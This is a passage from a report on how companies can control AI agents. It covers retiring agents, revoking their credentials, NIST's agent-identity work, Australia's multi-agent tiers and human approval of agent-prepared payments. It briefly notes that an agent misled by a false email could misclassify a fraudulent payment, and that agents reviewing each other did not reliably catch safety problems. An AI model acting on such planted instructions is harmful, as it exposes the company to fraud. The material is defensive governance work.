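To retire an agent, a company has to stop the program, cancel its credentials, disconnect it from other systems and remove any scripts it has scheduled. The precedent is poor, since the General Services Administration was late in removing access for nearly all custodians of its retired bots.

The federal inventories at least let agencies record that a tool has ended, and agencies marked about 9% of the uses in the 2025 list as retired. In June 2025 the IRS had nine uses labelled as retired and 14 as paused, but GAO thought these numbers might be too low because of cuts that year. In one case the IRS cancelled the contract for a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it, and officials can't keep an inventory accurate if nobody tells them that their tool is about to end.

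Credentials that expire within minutes solve part of the problem, but they don't help with tokens held by outside suppliers, such as the one the clerk created by clicking "Allow".

Oswal and Cadeddu suggest comparing the code that creates agents, the programs that are running, and the credentials the company has issued. An agent that appears in the code but never runs needs little attention. A running program whose credential appears in none of the company's code is much more worrying, because it might be a forgotten agent. They have written software to make this comparison but have not yet added it to their running system.

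### What official bodies have published

NIST's project on agent identity is directly relevant to companies, but it has not yet produced instructions they can follow. The concept paper that Booth and colleagues released in February 2026 consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how an agent can prove that it has the authority to act. Another is who decides, when an agent gains access to new tools, whether its user may see the information the agent can now combine.

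The paper proposes answering these questions with existing standards where possible. OAuth could handle permissions, and SPIFFE could give running programs a cryptographic identity. SCIM could create and remove agents' accounts across many systems, which would help when retiring agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, would test a design in its laboratory with commercial products and publish a practice guide.

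The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk by one of the paper's authors. Galluzzo refers to a "planned" demonstration project, but the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls it "potential". The centre has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously.

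NIST also asked separately for views on the security of agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) summarises the replies. Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others supported distinct identities, limited authority and very fast cancellation, and agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were a good foundation but incomplete for agents. Their agreement is not surprising, since some of them sell identity or security products, but it suggests that NIST would find willing suppliers for a demonstration.

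In Britain, the NCSC's advice on shadow IT and its warning about unapproved AI both apply to companies whose staff build agents, but neither explains in detail how to control them. Australia has gone further, with guidance on adopting agents from its cyber security centre and a report commissioned by its industry department. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides the use of agents into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.

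The tiers differ in how much a company can control. If the clerk's agent passes a task to the treasury department's agent, the company can register, limit and shut down both. If it negotiates with a supplier's agent, the company can log and limit its own agent but can't inspect or retire the supplier's. Reid and colleagues intend their report as practical guidance. It does not bind companies or commit the Australian government to a policy.

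### Approval, and what happens when people cannot keep up

Koch and Wellbrock describe three ways to set up an agent. A "read-first" agent can search and draft but cannot change records. A "prepare-and-approve" agent prepares a change for a person to confirm. A "standard-case" agent completes routine cases by itself and passes every exception to a person. They advise companies not to start with agents that make high-value payments on their own.

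The second arrangement copies the manager's release of payments on Thursdays. Separating duties this way is one of the best-established ideas in accounting, but it depends on how carefully the second person checks. The manager in the accounts team missed the changed account number, and people in the spreadsheet experiments missed many errors even though they were looking for them. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the safety gap, even when they had instructions to focus on safety.

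Agents can also produce work faster than people can review it. If an agent prepares 60 invoices a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, the manager needs two hours to check them all. With five such agents, the manager would need ten hours, more than a working day, and would probably start approving invoices without reading them.

The usual reply is to scale the checks to the risk. Suppose 57 of the 60 invoices match an order and request payment to an account the company has paid before, while three involve a new or changed account. The manager could spend ten minutes on each of those three, including a call to the supplier, and finish in half an hour. This would be quicker and catch more of the kind of fraud the accounts team missed. But the finance system should sort the invoices rather than the agent, because an agent misled by a false email might also classify the payment as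 routine. The company should still check a few of the other 57 at random, in case the sorting rule is wrong.

A second objection is that requiring approval leads people to hide their use of agents. If registering an agent takes six weeks, a clerk may run it under their own login. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that when a person has to register each agent before it can act, staff will either skip the step or find that it holds up their work. The earlier evidence partly supports this: slow official processes contributed to shadow systems at Central Queensland University, though other people built their own tools for different reasons.

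A fast approved route might help companies keep track of more of these agents. The NCSC already recommends a quick, simple process for requests about other technology. Sure argues that shared controls can speed teams up, because each team no longer has to build its own permissions and logs. A company could automatically approve read-only agents on a platform with those controls built in, and save its reviewers' time for agents that can change bank details. The proposal is sensible, but neither Sure nor Koch and Wellbrock followed a company to see whether employees used the approved route.

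Agents can also supply some of their own documentation. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any action that the company has not defined, and records the attempt. If the clerk's agent tries to change a supplier's payment terms, an administrator can see from the record that the agent needs a permission nobody had considered, and can define a rule for it. The system keeps one entry for each type of action, because an agent might retry an action thousands of times. It stores the names of fields, such as "account number", but not their contents, because nobody has yet decided which contents are confidential.

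This record is more reliable than the agent's own description of itself because a separate program creates it. The clerk also doesn't have to predict every permission in advance. But the system records only agents that request permission from it, and an agent working in the clerk's own browser session would never do so.
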